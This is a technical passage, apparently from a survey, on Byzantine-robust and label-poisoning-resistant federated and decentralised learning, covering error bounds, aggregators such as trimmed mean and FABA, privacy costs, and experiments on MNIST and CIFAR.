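The server may need many examples to detect the difference. If it draws n clean samples at random from the same mixture as the honest workers' data, its estimate of the honest gradient has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ² is the variance of a single sample's gradient. To distinguish two gradients that are δc apart, it needs n to be well above σ²/(δc)². If σ equals c, that threshold is 100 samples when one worker in ten is poisoned and 10,000 when one in a hundred is. A server with that many clean samples could train on them alone and have an error comparable to the bound.

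The server needs far fewer samples if it chooses them to settle the dispute. If one worker's messages mainly change how the model treats the digit 4, the server can check on a few correctly labelled 4s whether those changes raise or lower the loss. But if its clean images include no 4s, it cannot run this test, and a method that trusts only workers resembling the clean data may reject an honest worker for being different.

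This advantage is strongest when the server holds the entire training set, as is typical when training on a public cloud or with volunteers' computers. Karimireddy and colleagues cite several methods that overcome differences between workers in this setting. The server hands out the data to the workers, which it cannot do in federated learning.

### How different honest workers can be

The bound holds only if both explanations of the outlier are plausible. If the server knew that all honest workers had identical data, ξ would be zero, an outlier would have to be poisoned, and the bound would disappear. It also disappears when the model can fit every honest worker's data at once and B is small enough, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' result for large models, which has no error floor. In the email example, more informative features could have the same effect. A filter that also used the sender's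 address might fit both the bank's notices and the phishing emails, and the honest workers' gradients could then approach zero together.

Letting the honest spread grow with the gradient can make the outcome much worse. For (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, the bound of Allouah and colleagues in *Robust Distributed Learning* becomes

¼ · δ/(1 − (2 + B²)·δ) · G²,

which grows without limit as δ approaches the threshold mentioned earlier, 1/(2 + B²). Their construction for ten workers with one attacker has three groups:

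- One worker has the loss (α/2)·‖x − z‖², which is lowest at z.
- One worker has the loss (α/2)·‖x‖², which is lowest at 0.
- Eight workers have the loss ‖x‖²/(2K), which is also lowest at 0 but becomes very flat when K is large.

Either of the two workers with steep losses could be the attacker. If the worker at 0 is the attacker, the honest minimum is close to z, because the eight flat losses barely shift it. If the worker at z is the attacker, the honest minimum is at 0. The eight workers with flat losses are honest and form a large majority, but their gradients are too small to reveal which of the other two is the attacker. Once B² reaches 8, K can be arbitrarily large, and z can move farther from 0 as K grows, so the error has no upper limit.

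Allouah and colleagues suggest that this explains an experiment on digit images in which every worker held a single class. They trained a logistic regression model with ten honest workers and one to nine attackers that sent reversed gradients. Four robust aggregators, each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, all failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the workers, although earlier theory allowed up to one half. In their formula, a limit of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2.

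When A is finite, label poisoning cannot cause unlimited error, because averaging guarantees an error floor of δ²A² for any share of poisoned workers. A is infinite in the construction above because the steep and flat losses have different curvatures.

### Adding a privacy requirement

A trained model can reveal something about workers even when they keep their data to themselves. *Differential privacy* limits this by requiring that the published results be almost equally likely whether or not a given piece of data is changed. In the *user-level* version, that piece is all of one worker's data. A parameter ε sets how far the probabilities may differ, with smaller values giving stronger privacy. A second parameter, p, allows a small additional difference.

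Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, prove a lower bound for servers that must meet this requirement while facing workers that send arbitrary messages. They assume that the server itself is trustworthy and that the privacy threat comes from outside auditors or curious workers. In the notation used here, with D the number of parameters, the squared honest gradient is at least of order

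δG² + (1 + δ) · D·G²·log(1/p) / (ε²R²).

The first term is the familiar error from not knowing which workers are honest. The second is the error added by hiding each honest worker's contribution. It rises with the size of the model and falls with the square of the number of honest workers. Giving each worker more data does not reduce it in the worst case, because all of a worker's samples could be copies of one example.

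Xiang and colleagues prove a separate bound for the interaction between attacks and privacy, which produces the δ in the factor 1 + δ. Fewer than half the workers can be attackers, so this factor is always between 1 and 1.5. The theorem ignores constant factors, so the bound is in effect the sum of the error from attacks and the error from privacy. They also give an algorithm for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The algorithm's error matches the bound up to a constant.

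Whether privacy or poisoning contributes the larger error term depends largely on the number of workers. Suppose a model has 7,840 parameters, the size of softmax regression on MNIST without intercepts, with one worker in ten poisoned and ε just below 1. With 1,000 workers and p = 0.0001, both terms are about 0.1·G², ignoring constants. With 10,000 workers and p = 0.000001, the privacy term falls to about 0.0015·G², while the poisoning term is still 0.1·G². Adding workers therefore reduces the privacy term, but not the poisoning term if the poisoned share stays the same.

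The error added by privacy is present even without attackers, so it also affects a system that faces only label poisoning. The first term applies less directly, because the theorem lets attackers send anything. When A is finite, the bound of Peng and colleagues describes that part of the error more precisely.

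## Training without a central server

The results so far assume a server that receives a message from every worker in every round. In *decentralised* training there is no server, and each worker exchanges models only with its neighbours in a network. Some devices can only train this way, and He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, give the example of sensors that can reach only nearby sensors. Peng and colleagues (2026) extend their analysis of label poisoning to networks without a server.

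Each worker now keeps its own copy of the model. In one round, worker i does the following:

1. It computes its gradient at its own parameters xᵢ and takes a step: yᵢ = xᵢ − γ·∇fᵢ(xᵢ).
2. It sends yᵢ to its neighbours and receives their models.
3. It combines those models with its own, and the result becomes its new xᵢ.

Every worker therefore runs an aggregator, including the poisoned ones.

### Why averaging does not depend on the network's shape

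The counterpart of plain averaging is the *weighted mean*, in which worker i gives weight Eᵢⱼ to worker j's model. These weights form the *mixing matrix* E, which is *doubly stochastic* if the weights each worker gives sum to one and the weights each worker's model receives also sum to one. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) lists double stochasticity among the common assumptions in the field.

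Workers can compute such weights with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which needs only local information. Two neighbours give each other the weight 1/(n + 1), where n is the larger of their two neighbour counts. Each worker gives itself the remaining weight.

Because every model receives a total weight of one, mixing leaves the average of all the models unchanged, as *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) explains. Only the gradient steps move the average x̄:

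x̄ ← x̄ − γ · (1/W) · Σ ∇fᵢ(xᵢ), where the sum runs over all W workers.

This is the update a server would make by plain averaging, except that each worker computes its gradient at its own xᵢ instead of at x̄. The network's shape affects only how far the models are from x̄. Each gradient step pushes them apart by an amount proportional to γ, and each round of mixing multiplies their disagreement by at most s, which is below 1 in a connected network. With γ = 1/√K over K rounds, the squared disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The remaining error is of order δ²A², as with a server, and does not depend on s.

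The shape still affects how long training takes. The theorem of Peng and colleagues requires at least 24·L²·s²/(1 − s)² rounds. That is about 1,100·L² rounds for ten workers in a ring and about 14 million·L² for a hundred, because information takes much longer to travel around the larger ring.

The result also depends on the choice of weights. If each worker gives equal weight to its own model and each neighbour's, the matrix is generally not doubly stochastic. Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026) show in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* that a worker's long-run influence is then proportional to its number of neighbours plus one.

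Suppose the nine honest workers and one poisoned worker in the one-parameter example are connected in a star. If the poisoned worker is at the centre, equal weights give it 10/28 of the total influence, and training settles near x = 0.29, where the squared honest gradient is 0.51. If it is at the edge, its influence is 2/28 and the squared honest gradient is 0.02. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, the squared honest gradient is 0.04 in both cases, the same as with a central server.

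### The poisoned share of a neighbourhood

In a network, a robust aggregator compares only the models within one neighbourhood, so the share of poisoned workers in that neighbourhood matters. Peng and colleagues define δ_max as the largest such share in any honest worker's neighbourhood, which includes the worker itself. If one worker in ten is poisoned, the overall share δ is 0.1. But if the poisoned worker is one of an honest worker's only two neighbours, δ_max is at least 1/3.

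When A and ξ are of the same order, they find these error floors:

| Rule | Order of the floor |
|---|---|
| Weighted mean | δ²ξ² |
| Best majority-dominant robust rule | δ_max²ξ² |

A rule is *majority-dominant* if it returns the honest value whenever all the honest models in a neighbourhood are identical and outnumber the others. Trimmed mean, FABA and a version of IOS (iterative outlier scissor) have this property. Wu, Chen and Ling (2022) introduced IOS in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*. IOS works like FABA but uses a weighted average of the neighbourhood. Its upper bound matches the floor in the table when δ_max is small and the honest workers are well connected.

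Centered clipping and clipped gossip, its network version from He and colleagues, are not majority-dominant. Each worker starts from its own model and moves a limited distance towards each neighbour's model, so even a single outlier shifts the result slightly. The lower bound of order δ_max²ξ² therefore does not apply to either rule. The upper bound for clipped gossip is larger, of order δ_max·ξ².

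The proof of the lower bound uses a pair of indistinguishable scenarios, as in the server case. In every network it constructs, δ_max is no larger than δ. In its eight-worker example, half of all workers are poisoned but only a third of each honest worker's neighbourhood is. This leaves a gap, because the proof includes no network where δ is smaller than δ_max, which is the case where the comparison favours the weighted mean.

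The effect can also occur without a central server, as in a ring of thirty workers where every third worker has the loss ½(x + 1)² and the other twenty have ½(x − 1)². One worker in the smaller group is poisoned, and the other 29 workers are honest. Each worker applies trimmed mean to its own model and its two neighbours' models, which leaves only the middle value. Since every neighbourhood contains two workers from the larger group and one from the smaller, the smaller group's models never count, and all the workers settle at x = 1.

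The honest minimum is at x = 0.38, so the squared honest gradient at x = 1 is 0.39. The weighted mean settles near x = 0.33, where the squared honest gradient is 0.002. Here δ is 1/30, δ_max is 1/3, and A equals ξ. Nearly all of trimmed mean's error comes from ignoring nine honest workers that it cannot distinguish from the poisoned one.

He and colleagues point out that an attacker free to send anything can send a different message along each link, so its influence depends on the weight of its links to honest workers. The share of attackers in the whole network therefore hardly matters. A poisoned worker instead sends the same model to all its neighbours, and under the weighted mean its gradient enters the network's average with weight 1/W, however many links it has.

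### When the honest workers are poorly connected

If the only path between two groups of honest workers runs through a poisoned worker, a robust rule that discards the poisoned worker's models also stops the two groups from learning from each other. For this reason, He and colleagues treat training on all the honest data as impossible if removing the attackers disconnects the network.

Label poisoning is less damaging here. The poisoned worker still mixes its neighbours' models correctly and adds only its own false gradients, so under the weighted mean it relays honest information from one side to the other.

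Robust rules can lose their guarantee even in a connected honest network. The theorem of Peng and colleagues for these rules requires

λ < 1 and ρ < (1 − λ)/4.

Here ρ is the contraction constant within a neighbourhood. Each honest worker's total is the sum of the absolute differences between the weight it gives each honest worker's model and that worker's long-run influence, and λ is the largest of these totals. If a worker's neighbourhood holds a share q of all honest influence, its total is at least 2·(1 − q), so the condition λ < 1 requires every honest worker's neighbourhood to hold more than half of the honest influence. If all honest workers have equal influence, each needs direct links to about half of the others, which few large networks could provide.

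The condition on ρ is also strict. FABA's constant from the server analysis, 2δ/(1 − 3δ), is below 1/4 only if fewer than one worker in eleven is poisoned. With one poisoned worker in ten, the theorem with this constant gives no guarantee for FABA on any network, even one where every worker is linked to every other.

These are conditions for one proof, and a rule may work well without meeting them. But sparse networks are also difficult in a different analysis, *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, where Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) let attackers send arbitrary messages. They measure how well the honest workers are connected by the *algebraic connectivity* μ of the honest network. It is zero if that network is in separate pieces and, with links of weight one, equals the number of honest workers if every pair is linked. Let b be the largest number of attackers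 next to any honest worker. They prove that no rule can have a guarantee based on μ and b alone unless μ > 2b, and they give a practical clipping rule that has one when μ > 4b.

Their rule clips the differences between a worker's model and its neighbours' models. They note that robustly averaging the models themselves gives a biased estimate of the overall mean on sparse networks when workers' data differ.

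Robust rules can prevent workers from agreeing even when there are no attackers. Wu and colleagues show this with two groups, or "castles", of three honest workers each. Each worker is linked to everyone except one counterpart in the other group. If the groups start at their own separate minima, every worker has three copies of its own group's value, counting its own, and two of the other's. The median returns the worker's own value in every round, so the two groups never agree.

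### Experiments on three networks

Peng and colleagues tested ten workers, one of them poisoned, on three networks:

- **Two-castle:** the same design with five workers per castle. Each worker has links to all the others but one, so δ_max is 1/9.
- **Line:** the workers stand in a row, and the poisoned worker separates the honest ones into two groups.
- **Fan:** the nine honest workers form a line, and the poisoned worker has a link to each of them. The workers at the ends have only one honest neighbour, so δ_max is 1/3.

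The experiments used softmax regression on MNIST and a deep image network, ResNet18, on CIFAR100, which contains small images in 100 classes. In the most uneven split, each worker held images of one MNIST digit or of ten CIFAR100 classes. The poisoned worker used static flipping. The robust rules included RFA, which is based on the geometric median, and LFighter, which clusters gradients to find flipped labels.

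| Network | Evenly split data | Mildly uneven data | Most uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | All rules close to training without an attack | FABA and IOS best | Weighted mean among the best |
| Line | All rules close to training without an attack | Every rule loses accuracy | Weighted mean best |
| Fan | Robust rules such as IOS beat the weighted mean | Robust rules begin to lose accuracy | Weighted mean best |

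The weighted mean thus has an advantage only when the data are very uneven, and the advantage is clearest on the line and the fan. On the line, trimmed mean, FABA, IOS, RFA and LFighter all lost much of their accuracy. The two clipping rules are not among them, which fits their design, because clipping shortens the poisoned worker's contribution but still lets some of it through.

Part of the drop in accuracy on the line may come from testing the average of all the honest workers' models. If the two sides have learned different networks, averaging their parameters can produce a model that is worse than either.

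The theory gives little basis for predicting the ranking on the two-castle graph, because with δ = 1/10 and δ_max = 1/9 the two floors differ by a factor of only 1.23, far less than the constants that the theorems leave out. An additional experiment on this graph used a larger network, ResNet34, and the Tiny-ImageNet dataset. The weighted mean did worse than the robust rules on evenly split and mildly uneven data, and came second, slightly behind RFA, on the most uneven data. It stayed among the top three when two or three of the ten workers were poisoned, and when the number of workers grew to 20 or 30 with one poisoned.

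The fan is a better test because its floors differ by a factor of 11. Gaucher and colleagues' analysis separates the two graphs in the same way. With links of weight one, the algebraic connectivity of the honest workers is 7 in the two-castle graph, above the 4 that the clipping rule requires when b = 1. In the fan it is 0.12, far below the minimum of 2 for any rule.

Peng and colleagues' published code also includes an option for dynamic flipping, but the paper reports results only for the static kind.

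The theorems cover only workers that use full gradients. The softmax experiments meet this condition, but the neural network experiments do not, because they used random batches of 32 images. Peng and colleagues leave a tight upper bound for sampled gradients to future work and expect it to require techniques that reduce sampling noise.

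## Whether model poisoning does more harm than poisoned data

A worker that can send any message can also send what a worker with poisoned labels would send, so the worst model-poisoning attack does at least as much harm as the worst label poisoning. Against plain averaging, model poisoning can do far more harm. Against robust aggregators, the answer depends on whether harm is measured as error on the honest workers' training data or on new data.

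### What each attacker controls

| | Model poisoning | Data poisoning | Label poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker chooses | The message itself | Features and labels | Labels only |
| When it chooses | Afresh in every round | Before training | Before training, or every round with dynamic flipping |
| What limits the message | Nothing | The loss function | The loss function and the true features |

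In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, model poisoners can work together and read everything the honest workers and the server exchange. Data poisoners can know the honest workers' data distributions, but they must commit to a dataset before training starts, and each then sends the gradients of one fixed loss throughout training.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) introduces the *counter-gradient attack*, which shows what an attacker gains by choosing its message freely. The attacker knows the step size and the last two models, so it can work out the sum of the other workers' gradients from how the model changed. It then sends the message that would move the model to its target if the other workers sent the same gradients again.

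Suppose nine honest workers each have the loss ½(x − 1)², a tenth worker is an attacker, and the model is at rest at x = 1. The server averages the ten gradients it receives and uses a step size of 0.1. To move the model to x = −5, the attacker sends 600 as its gradient. The average is then 60, and the model reaches −5 in one step. There the honest gradients sum to −54, so the attacker sends 54 from then on to cancel them and keep the model at −5. The same method works for a target as distant as −5 million. In the earlier version of this example, the worker with poisoned data moved the model only from 1 to 0.8.

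False labels cannot produce arbitrarily long messages in softmax regression, where the disturbance A is finite. A server can impose a similar limit on model poisoners. If images have 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, no feature vector is longer than 28, so no correct softmax gradient is longer than 39.6. The server can shorten any longer message to that length without changing honest workers' messages. An attacker's message then lies at most 79.2 from the honest average, so averaging's error floor of δ²A² applies to model poisoning too. The model poisoner is still the stronger attacker because it can send any vector within the limit, while false labels can produce only a finite number of messages.

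### Turning a gradient attack into data

Critics of research on model poisoning had argued that arbitrary messages are unrealistic when most workers are trustworthy machines. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues replied that poisoned data can do the same harm as such messages in at least some systems.

Their proof concerns *personalised* federated learning, where each user i has a local model θᵢ and the server keeps a shared model x. Training minimises

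Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ) + λ · Σ ‖x − θᵢ‖²,

where Lᵢ is the user's loss on its own data and λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the local models towards the shared one. Each user sends the server the gradient of its own penalty with respect to x, which is 2λ(x − θᵢ). The shared model therefore settles at the average of the local models. As λ grows, the system approaches ordinary federated learning.

The central assumption is that users get the model their data describe. If a user labels enough examples in line with some model, its local model must come arbitrarily close to that model with high probability, whatever fixed datasets the other users hold. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this *local PAC\* learning*, after the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. They also assume convex losses, a constant step size and an attack whose messages converge. The conversion then has two steps:

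1. Suppose the attacker's messages converge to g and bring the shared model to a target z. A local model fixed at θ = z − g/(2λ) would send the same message, because 2λ(z − θ) = g.
2. The attacker draws random inputs and labels them as the model θ would. With enough of this data, the system learns a local model close to θ, and the shared model ends up as close to z as the attacker likes.

For example, if nine honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 1, an attacker that wants the shared model at −5 needs a local model at −59, since the average of nine 1s and −59 is −5. It labels its data to produce that local model and does everything else correctly. It could even hand over its whole dataset and prove that it computed every message as required.

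Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression satisfy the central assumption. Deep networks generally do not, because different parameter settings can compute the same function, so the data do not determine a single model. The theory still applies to a network's last layer if the earlier layers stay frozen. To use the more efficient attacks there, the attacker must also construct inputs that the frozen layers turn into the desired values.

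In principle, the result still holds when the attacker can change only labels, because step 2 gives false labels to random inputs. But the attacker must be able to add unlimited examples, and each user's loss must be a sum over examples rather than an average. At the end of training, the gradient of the user's data loss balances the pull of the penalty, so the user's message equals that gradient apart from a small regularisation term. In softmax regression with J examples, the gradient of a summed loss can be up to √2·J times as long as the longest feature vector, so the attacker gains power by adding examples. Averaging the loss removes the factor J and leaves the usual limit of √2. The workers in the analysis of Peng and colleagues average their losses over equal numbers of samples, so their label poisoners cannot gain power by adding examples.

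Attacking linear regression takes far less data, because its labels can be any size. A single false example can move the shared model to any target, but its features must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number. An outlier check could catch such an example. The attacker can avoid extreme features by using many examples instead, but the number of examples required also grows with the square of the number of users.

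In an experiment on MNIST, Farhadkhani and colleagues set one attacker against ten honest users with 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. It succeeded with 2,000 images, 3.3% of the honest total, but it generated those images itself. It placed them near points where its own model gave all ten digits about equal probability, and some had pixel values that no real image has. With valid pixel values, the attack needed about 100,000 images, and the researchers tested it against only two honest users. They also started training near the model they expected it to reach, because convergence was slow. Neither version is label poisoning, since the attacker made up the features.

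Penalising the distance ‖x − θᵢ‖ instead of its square offers some protection, because no user's message can then have a norm greater than λ. The counter-gradient attack on MNIST failed under this penalty. Gradient attacks and poisoned data remain equivalent, but both are weaker.

Because of the equivalence, limits on robustness to model poisoning also apply to data poisoning. If a fraction δ of users is poisoned, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model lies closer to the average of the honest users' preferred models than δ/(1 − δ) times the largest distance between two of those preferred models. With one poisoned user in ten, the limit is one ninth of that largest distance. As in the earlier impossibility proof, the limit exists because an algorithm cannot reliably distinguish a poisoned outlier from one that is merely unusual.

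El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's label-flipping attack uses the same idea without changing the features, but its messages can generally only approximate those of a gradient attacker.

### The same order of error on training data

If bad data are the realistic threat, defending against arbitrary messages might be a waste. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, conclude that it is not. They measure error as the excess honest loss, f(x) − f*, where f* is the lowest value the honest objective can take. Their main assumptions, besides smooth losses, are:

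- The honest workers' root-mean-square heterogeneity is at most ζ.
- The squared honest gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss. This is the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which ensures that the gradient is small only where the loss is close to its minimum.
- Fewer than half the workers are corrupted.

Under these conditions, the smallest error any algorithm can guarantee is of order δζ²/μ, whether the corrupted workers send arbitrary messages or only hold bad data.

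The lower limit comes from an example in which an outlier could be either poisoned or honest, as in the earlier impossibility proof. Suppose nine workers have the loss (μ/2)·x² and the tenth has (μ/2)·(x − 3ζ/μ)². If the tenth is poisoned, the honest minimum is at 0. If it is honest and one of the others is poisoned, the minimum is at ζ/(3μ). A server that cannot tell which is true does best by choosing the midpoint, where the excess loss is ζ²/(72μ), or about 0.014·ζ²/μ. Farhadkhani and colleagues use losses with half this curvature, which miss their own condition by a factor of two. Correcting the example halves their constant.

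False labels alone can create this case. The losses are those of a regression with a single feature that always equals 1, and the workers differ only in their labels.

For the upper limit, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that trimmed mean with momentum achieves an error of the same order even against arbitrary messages. With full gradients, the descent inequality from earlier is enough to see why. If e is the excess loss before a round, the excess loss afterwards is at most

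(1 − γμ)·e + (γ/2)·κζ²,

where κ is the aggregator's constant based on the mean squared distance. The excess loss therefore settles at or below κζ²/(2μ). For trimmed mean, κ is roughly proportional to δ when few workers are corrupted, so the upper and lower limits have the same order.

Bounds of the same order can still differ greatly. With one corrupted worker in ten, trimmed mean's κ is at most 0.84, so the guarantee for full gradients is 0.42·ζ²/μ, about 30 times the lower limit. For sampled gradients, the constant in Farhadkhani and colleagues' theorem gives 3.8·ζ²/μ, about 270 times the lower limit. Model poisoning could therefore do several times more harm than poisoned data without contradicting the result.

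Training also needs a similar number of rounds under the two threats. The part of this number caused by sampling noise grows in proportion to (1 + the number of corrupted workers)/W, so the first corrupted worker roughly doubles it. The upper bound on this part contains an extra factor of L/μ, where L is the smoothness constant. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that this factor is unavoidable for the class of losses they study.

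### One bad worker or a few bad samples everywhere

Farhadkhani and colleagues also allow every otherwise honest worker to have some corrupted samples. This setting suits ordinary labelling mistakes because it excludes only the mislabelled samples from the honest objective.

If a share δ of the workers has entirely corrupted data and each of the others has b corrupted samples out of m, the best achievable error is of order

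δζ²/μ + (b/m)·σ²/μ,

where σ² is the variance of the gradients within one worker's correct data.

A fully poisoned worker can look like an honest worker with unusual data, and heterogeneity determines how unusual an honest worker's data can be. A corrupted sample only has to look like an unusual sample from the same worker. The lower bound for this second term uses the same kind of example within a single worker. Most of the worker's samples have one value, a few have another, and nobody can tell whether those few are false or merely rare. The example works even if all the workers have identical datasets, so it does not depend on heterogeneity.

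In the algorithm that achieves this error, each worker computes a gradient for every sample and takes the trimmed mean of those gradients. The server then takes the trimmed mean of the workers' results.

Suppose a tenth of all the data is false. The error is of order 0.1·ζ²/μ if all the false data belongs to one worker in ten, and of order 0.1·σ²/μ if it is spread evenly over all the workers. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that concentrated poisoning is the greater threat when workers' data differ, but by their formula this is true only if ζ² is larger than σ², ignoring constants. When all the workers have the same data, ζ is zero, so a fully poisoned minority causes no lasting error, but false data spread over all the workers still does.

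### Errors on new data

A spam filter also has to work on emails it did not see in training. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* compares the threats by the *generalisation error* under each, which is the expected difference between the honest workers' loss on new data and their loss on their training data.

The analysis uses *uniform stability*. Suppose one honest worker replaces a single training sample and the server repeats the training run. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if no such replacement changes the expected loss on any test example by more than ε. The generalisation error is then at most ε. This is because the expected loss on a training sample differs from that on a new sample only because the model has trained on the first, and stability limits the effect of training on any one sample.

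The main results assume smooth, convex losses whose gradients are never longer than C. The aggregator, *smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging* (SMEA), looks for the R messages that agree best and averages them. With one parameter, these are the R numbers with the lowest variance. After T rounds with step size γ and J samples per worker, data poisoning leaves the algorithm stable to within

2γC²T · (δ/(1 − δ) + 1/(RJ)).

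The second term is present even without an attack. The first is the error that poisoned data adds, and no analysis of SMEA could lower it by more than a constant factor. If at least a third of the workers send arbitrary messages instead, the added error is at least of order √(δ/(1 − 2δ)), which grows much faster as δ approaches one half.

The proof for poisoned data compares two training runs that differ in one honest sample. SMEA may choose different workers in the two runs, but at least 2R − W workers are in both selections. Their gradient steps cannot push the two models apart, because a gradient step on a smooth, convex loss never increases the distance between two starting points. This is true even of poisoned workers, because their losses are also smooth, convex and fixed. The other selected workers, at most W − R in each run, can push the models apart, but their gradients have length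 at most C. The changed sample adds the small second term.

Dynamic flipping falls outside this theorem because its labels depend on the model. In softmax regression, it gives each sample the largest loss that any label could produce. That loss is a fixed, convex function, but its gradient jumps whenever the least likely class changes, and the proof requires a continuous gradient.

A three-worker example shows how one sample can matter so much. Each worker's loss is z·x, so its gradient is z whatever the model x is. The workers' values of z are 0, −C and slightly less than C. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and the value near C, and the model moves down by about γC/2 per round. If one of the first worker's samples changes from 0 to −C, that worker's gradient becomes slightly negative. The server then averages it with −C and ignores the third worker instead of the second, so the model moves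 up. The two runs separate by about γC per round.

A model poisoner can do more than a data poisoner. If two honest workers send C and −C while the attacker sends 2C, SMEA averages C and 2C to get 1.5C, which is larger than any correct gradient. If one honest sample changes from C to 0, the attacker notices the slightly different message and switches to an enormous number. SMEA discards that number and averages the two honest messages, so the model hardly moves. The runs with and without the changed sample therefore separate by about 1.5γC per round. A data poisoner could not send 2C or react to the change.

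The difference grows as the share of attackers approaches half. With 50 attackers among 102 workers, the same strategy separates the runs by 3.5γC per round, while poisoned data can separate them by at most about 1.9γC if each worker has many samples.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* also constructs data for which this instability produces generalisation error. Each worker has one sample, and the generalisation error equals the instability divided by 4R. The error is therefore small when there are many honest workers, but the ratio between the errors under the two threats is the same as the ratio between the instabilities. Up to a constant factor, that ratio is at least 2 when a third of the workers are attackers and exceeds √W/2 when almost half are.

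Nobody has proved a gap of this kind when attackers make up less than one third of the workers. In that range, the known lower bound for model poisoning is of order δ/(1 − 2δ), and the paper conjectures that this is the true order for SMEA with full gradients. With one attacker in ten, this expression equals 0.125, compared with 0.111 for δ/(1 − δ). In a simulation with 15 workers, model poisoning produced clearly more generalisation error than poisoned data even below one third, but the error may be larger only by a constant factor.

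The gap between model poisoning and data poisoning appears on new data but not in the order of the training error because the two analyses use different facts. The proof that bounds the training error uses only how far the server's message is from the honest gradient in each round, not the fact that a message computed from poisoned data is a real gradient. The stability analysis compares two whole training runs, and there that fact limits how far apart the models can drift. The 2024 analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues does not conflict with this, because its main theorems let workers draw fresh samples in every round, so there is no fixed training set on which the model could do better than on new data.

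A cryptographic *zero-knowledge proof* lets a worker show, without revealing its data, that it computed its message correctly from a dataset it committed to earlier. Requiring this proof limits a model poisoner to poisoning its data, but the proof is just as valid if the labels are false.

### Too conservative, or optimal?

Peng and colleagues call robust aggregators "too conservative" for label poisoning, while Farhadkhani and colleagues concluded in 2024 that these aggregators give optimal protection against data poisoning, which includes label poisoning. The two claims do not conflict, because they concern different sets of problems.

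| | Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on honest workers' spread | ζ, the root-mean-square distance | ξ, the largest distance |
| Limit on the disturbance | None | A |
| Measure of error | Excess honest loss | Squared honest gradient |
| Smallest error any rule can guarantee | Order δζ²/μ | Order δ²·min{A², ξ²} |
| Rule shown to achieve it | Trimmed mean with momentum | Averaging, if A is at most of the order of ξ |

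Peng and colleagues describe the earlier work as considering only unbounded disturbances. More precisely, that work sets no limit on disturbances, but the disturbance in its hardest case is finite, at ζ·√((1 − δ)/δ). This equals 3ζ when one worker in ten is poisoned, about 10ζ for one in a hundred and about 32ζ for one in a thousand. If A can be only a few times ζ, this case cannot occur when poisoned workers are rare.

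Suppose one worker in a hundred is poisoned and A, ξ and ζ are all equal. With full gradients, the excess loss from averaging is at most δ²A²/(2μ), or 0.00005·ζ²/μ. The lower limit of Farhadkhani and colleagues, with the corrected constant, is 0.0013·ζ²/μ, about 25 times larger. Averaging can do better than this because the limit on A excludes the case that produces the lower limit.

Without a limit on A, averaging has no guarantee. In the ten-worker regression example, suppose the poisoned worker's false label is 1,000·ζ/μ instead of 3ζ/μ. Averaging then settles at x = 100·ζ/μ, with an excess loss of 5,000·ζ²/μ. Trimmed mean discards the outlier and stays at the honest minimum. With the original label of 3ζ/μ, averaging's worst excess loss is 0.045·ζ²/μ, about three times the smallest possible.

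Which result applies therefore depends on whether A is finite for the task. It is finite for softmax regression but generally not for regression on unbounded numbers. When A is unbounded, robust aggregation is the safer choice, even if the attacker can change only labels.

A similar difference affects the generalisation results. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* excludes plain averaging because it has "no optimization guarantees" when workers misbehave. This is true if those workers can send arbitrary messages. Under data poisoning, however, the paper's assumption that no gradient is longer than C means that A is at most 2C, so averaging has an error floor of at most 4δ²C².

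Averaging also avoids the instability that comes from choosing between workers. If all W losses are fixed, smooth and convex, replacing one honest sample changes the loss on any test example by at most 2γC²T/(WJ), however many workers are poisoned. Averaging can still produce a bad model, because stability only keeps the loss on new data close to the loss on training data, and both may be high.

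## What the experiments show

Peng and colleagues tested their theory in simulations with ten workers, one of them poisoned. They trained three models: softmax regression on MNIST, a network with two layers of 50 neurons on MNIST, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They compared five aggregators: plain averaging, trimmed mean, FABA, centered clipping and LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels. As a baseline, they trained each model by averaging without an attack.

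### Three ways of dividing the images

| Model | Random split | Mildly uneven split (β = 1) | One class per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | Averaging clearly lowest | FABA and LFighter best | Averaging best |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | All close to the baseline | All close to the baseline | Averaging best, trimmed mean fails |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | All close to the baseline, except clipping under dynamic flipping | Averaging, FABA and LFighter best | Averaging best, trimmed mean fails |

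This pattern fits the earlier measurements. Averaging performed best every time only when each worker held data from a single class, the split in which ξ came close to A.

The results for the random split fit the theory less well. Because ξ is small in this split, robust aggregators have the lower error floor, but averaging was about as accurate as they were in the two neural networks. A likely reason is that accuracy does not measure this kind of error. When one worker in ten flips all its labels and the images are divided at random, about a tenth of the images of each digit have a false label. A flexible model can learn those proportions, giving the true label a probability of 0.9 and the false one 0.1. It still classifies every image correctly, but the honest gradient is not zero. For the earlier phishing email with features (3, 4), the squared honest gradient at these probabilities is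 0.5. Softmax regression is too simple to learn the proportions for each image separately, so the false labels shift the boundaries between its classes and reduce its accuracy.

### From a few false labels to many

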